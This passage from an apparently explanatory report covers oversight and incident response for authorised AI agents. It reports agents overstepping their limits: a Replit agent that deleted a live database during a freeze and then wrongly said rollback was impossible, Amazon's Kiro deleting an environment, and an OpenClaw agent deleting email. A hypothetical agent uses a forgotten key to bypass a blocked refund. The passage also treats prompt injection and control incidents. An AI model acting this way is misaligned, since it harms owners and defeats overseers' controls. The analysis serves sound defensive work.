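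AWS also says that reflexive approval shifts liability to reviewers "who have been placed in a position to fail". If the shop sends one employee 400 requests in an eight-hour day, that employee has 72 seconds for each if they take no breaks. The shop chose that workload, so it should answer for most of what the employee misses.

### What approval rates show

There are few public measurements, and the best known come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In a March 2026 article on the agent's automatic approval mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. That rate is consistent with people approving by reflex, but careful users would also have accepted about 93% of requests if that share of the proposed actions had been harmless.

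An earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, found that new users let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching the agent and stepping in. That may work well for code, where a programmer can restore an earlier version, but much less well for payments.

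The shop needs to know how many harmful actions people approve, which neither set of figures measures. It can estimate this with the deliberately wrong recommendations described earlier. If staff catch 40 out of 50, the catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A falling rate would be a reason to send them fewer requests.

Developers can reduce the number of permission requests in several ways. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, where it could work freely within set limits, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions once instead of approving each one separately. This suits work with predictable steps. In the kettle example, a person approving a plan before the agent had looked up the order would either leave out the late refund or approve it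 without knowing it was late.

### Incidents with valid permissions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He described the events on X as they happened. After he declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the live database, including records on about 1,200 executives. The agent's output then stated that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data.

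Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Without that separation, the freeze was only an instruction in the agent's history, and the agent's credentials still worked on live data. Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it was better placed than its customer to prevent the deletion.

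A second case shows that companies can disagree about the cause even when the facts are fairly clear. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025 by deleting and recreating an environment. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool could have produced the same result. It said the interruption affected only one service in one region.

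Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion. But the role only permitted the deletion, along with many other actions, and the agent's output selected it. A human engineer with the same role might never have considered deleting the environment. The missing control was a second person's approval before a person or program could destroy a live environment. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which covers both people and agents.

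Also in February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an agent had deleted much of her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for confirmation, and this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software shortened the agent's history to make room. This removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting email. She couldn't stop it by sending messages from her phone and had to run to the computer.

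Two controls were missing. Code outside the model should have held each deletion until Yue confirmed it, because a rule kept only in the history is lost if that part of the history is removed. She also needed a way to end the program from her phone. Yue was the user, the deploying organisation and the owner, which is common with personal agents and leaves nobody else to provide either control.

An attacker can also misuse valid permissions by hijacking an AI tool that a company built for its own staff. Suppose an intruder gains control of an agent that prepares supplier payments for the shop's finance team. To guard against this, the shop needs a firm limit on what the tool can pay, and it should require confirmation of large transfers through a channel the tool can't write to. The inventory of agents should include internal tools like this one.

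### When an incident has no intruder

Companies use a definition of "incident" to decide when to call in the response team, preserve evidence and notify others. The definition in US federal law, which NIST's incident guide also uses, covers an event that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority". Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST in March 2026 that this definition doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The agents used by Lemkin and Yue, for example, had valid access to everything they deleted.

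The definition also covers violations of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable-use policies, which weakens the objection somewhat. If the freeze on Lemkin's database had been a formal security policy, breaking it would arguably have met the definition. But the result would then depend on whether someone had written the right policy beforehand, and the difficulty with agents is that they take steps nobody listed.

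Some official material still begins with attacks on AI. Nelson's (2026) *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, presented at NIST's May workshop, gives a working definition that covers AI as the victim or target. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, from the same event, proposed two separate streams of work. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety.

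In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition that starts from the agent. The document uses the term "SI control incident". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order changed only the name, so an "SI agent" in these documents may run on an ordinary model. Documents issued before the order keep their old wording, so anyone searching for US guidance now has to try both terms.

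A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures its operator imposed to define the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the agencies don't treat a prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The table applies both definitions to the shop. Its answers are interpretations, since neither definition mentions such cases.

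| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A courier's injected sentence causes a refund on a stranger's order | Probably | No, because an attacker directed it |
| The agent finds an abandoned key and uses it to pay a refund that policy had blocked | Probably | Yes |
| The agent deletes live order records during a freeze | Only if the freeze was a security policy | Yes |
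| The agent pays $30 twice after a lost reply | Probably not | Probably not, because it is small and defeats no control |

The double refund still falls outside both definitions, although it is the event the shop is most likely to experience. The definitions are reasonable for a national reporting scheme but too narrow for the shop's own records. The October document also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The shop could record its small errors in a similar way, because fifty double refunds have a common cause worth fixing.

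The new definition is also hard to apply quickly, because whether an event is an attack or a control incident depends on its cause, which the shop may not know for days. When the agent refunds a stranger's order, staff have to find out whether the history contained an instruction to do so. They should respond to the harm first, by stopping the agent and saving the full record, and classify the event later.

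### Official guidance at the end of 2026

Much of the guidance that would help a company such as the shop is unfinished.

| Guidance | Status |
|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Published in spring 2026 |
| *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* | Version 1.0, October 2026, voluntary |
| NIST control overlays for single agents and for groups of agents | Proposed, no draft listed |
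| NIST project on agent identity and authorization | Concept paper and summary of comments published, practical resources planned |
| Update to NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61 | Listed as future work |

NSA (2026) announced the joint guidance at the end of April, and CISA (2026) followed a day later. Its most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A $30 refund is probably low-risk, but the agent also reads addresses and order histories, so a strict reader could exclude the task. The guidance also gives detailed advice on high-stakes actions, which suggests that the agencies expect companies to go further. They also recommend considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether the company could simplify or drop the task. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security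 Centre again urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August.

The October practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The agencies advise designing security to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. For the shop, that means assuming its own agent may use a forgotten key.

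NIST's overlays for SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, matter more for ordinary companies. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists five proposed uses, including single agents and groups of agents. The only overlay text on the page is an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, a different kind of system. The October update changed the project's abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS but added nothing on agents.

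The identity project is somewhat further along. NIST plans more blog posts, an online resource hub and formal publications, and it intends the next post to cover principles for identity and authorization. A separate NIST report, AI 800-5, summarises responses to its January request for information on agent security. Respondents widely agreed that security concerns are holding back adoption, and NIST also recorded requests for implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards.

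Whatever NIST publishes will be voluntary, but a company may find it hard to ignore. Suppose the shop's agent sends customers' order histories to a stranger, and the customers sue. Their lawyer could ask why the shop kept no registry of agents when agencies in five countries had recommended one. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect voluntary standards to become binding in practice partly through lawsuits like this.

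NIST guidance could also favour some firms. Compliance costs burden small companies more, and the App Association, which represents small developers, was the only respondent to raise this directly. It warned NIST against guidance that assumes the resources of a giant cloud provider. Agent identity is the clearest case, since several vendors want NIST to adopt their own design as the foundation, and competitors would have to build on whichever one it chose.

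Wallsten and Oh Lam don't regard capture by one company as a major problem at present. The respondents work at many layers, from models and sign-in systems to monitoring and sandboxes, and no layer is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the framework. Wallsten and Oh Lam worry more that the standards process will favour one design. NIST could lower that risk by specifying testable results, such as a disabled agent losing access within a minute, and leaving the choice of product open.
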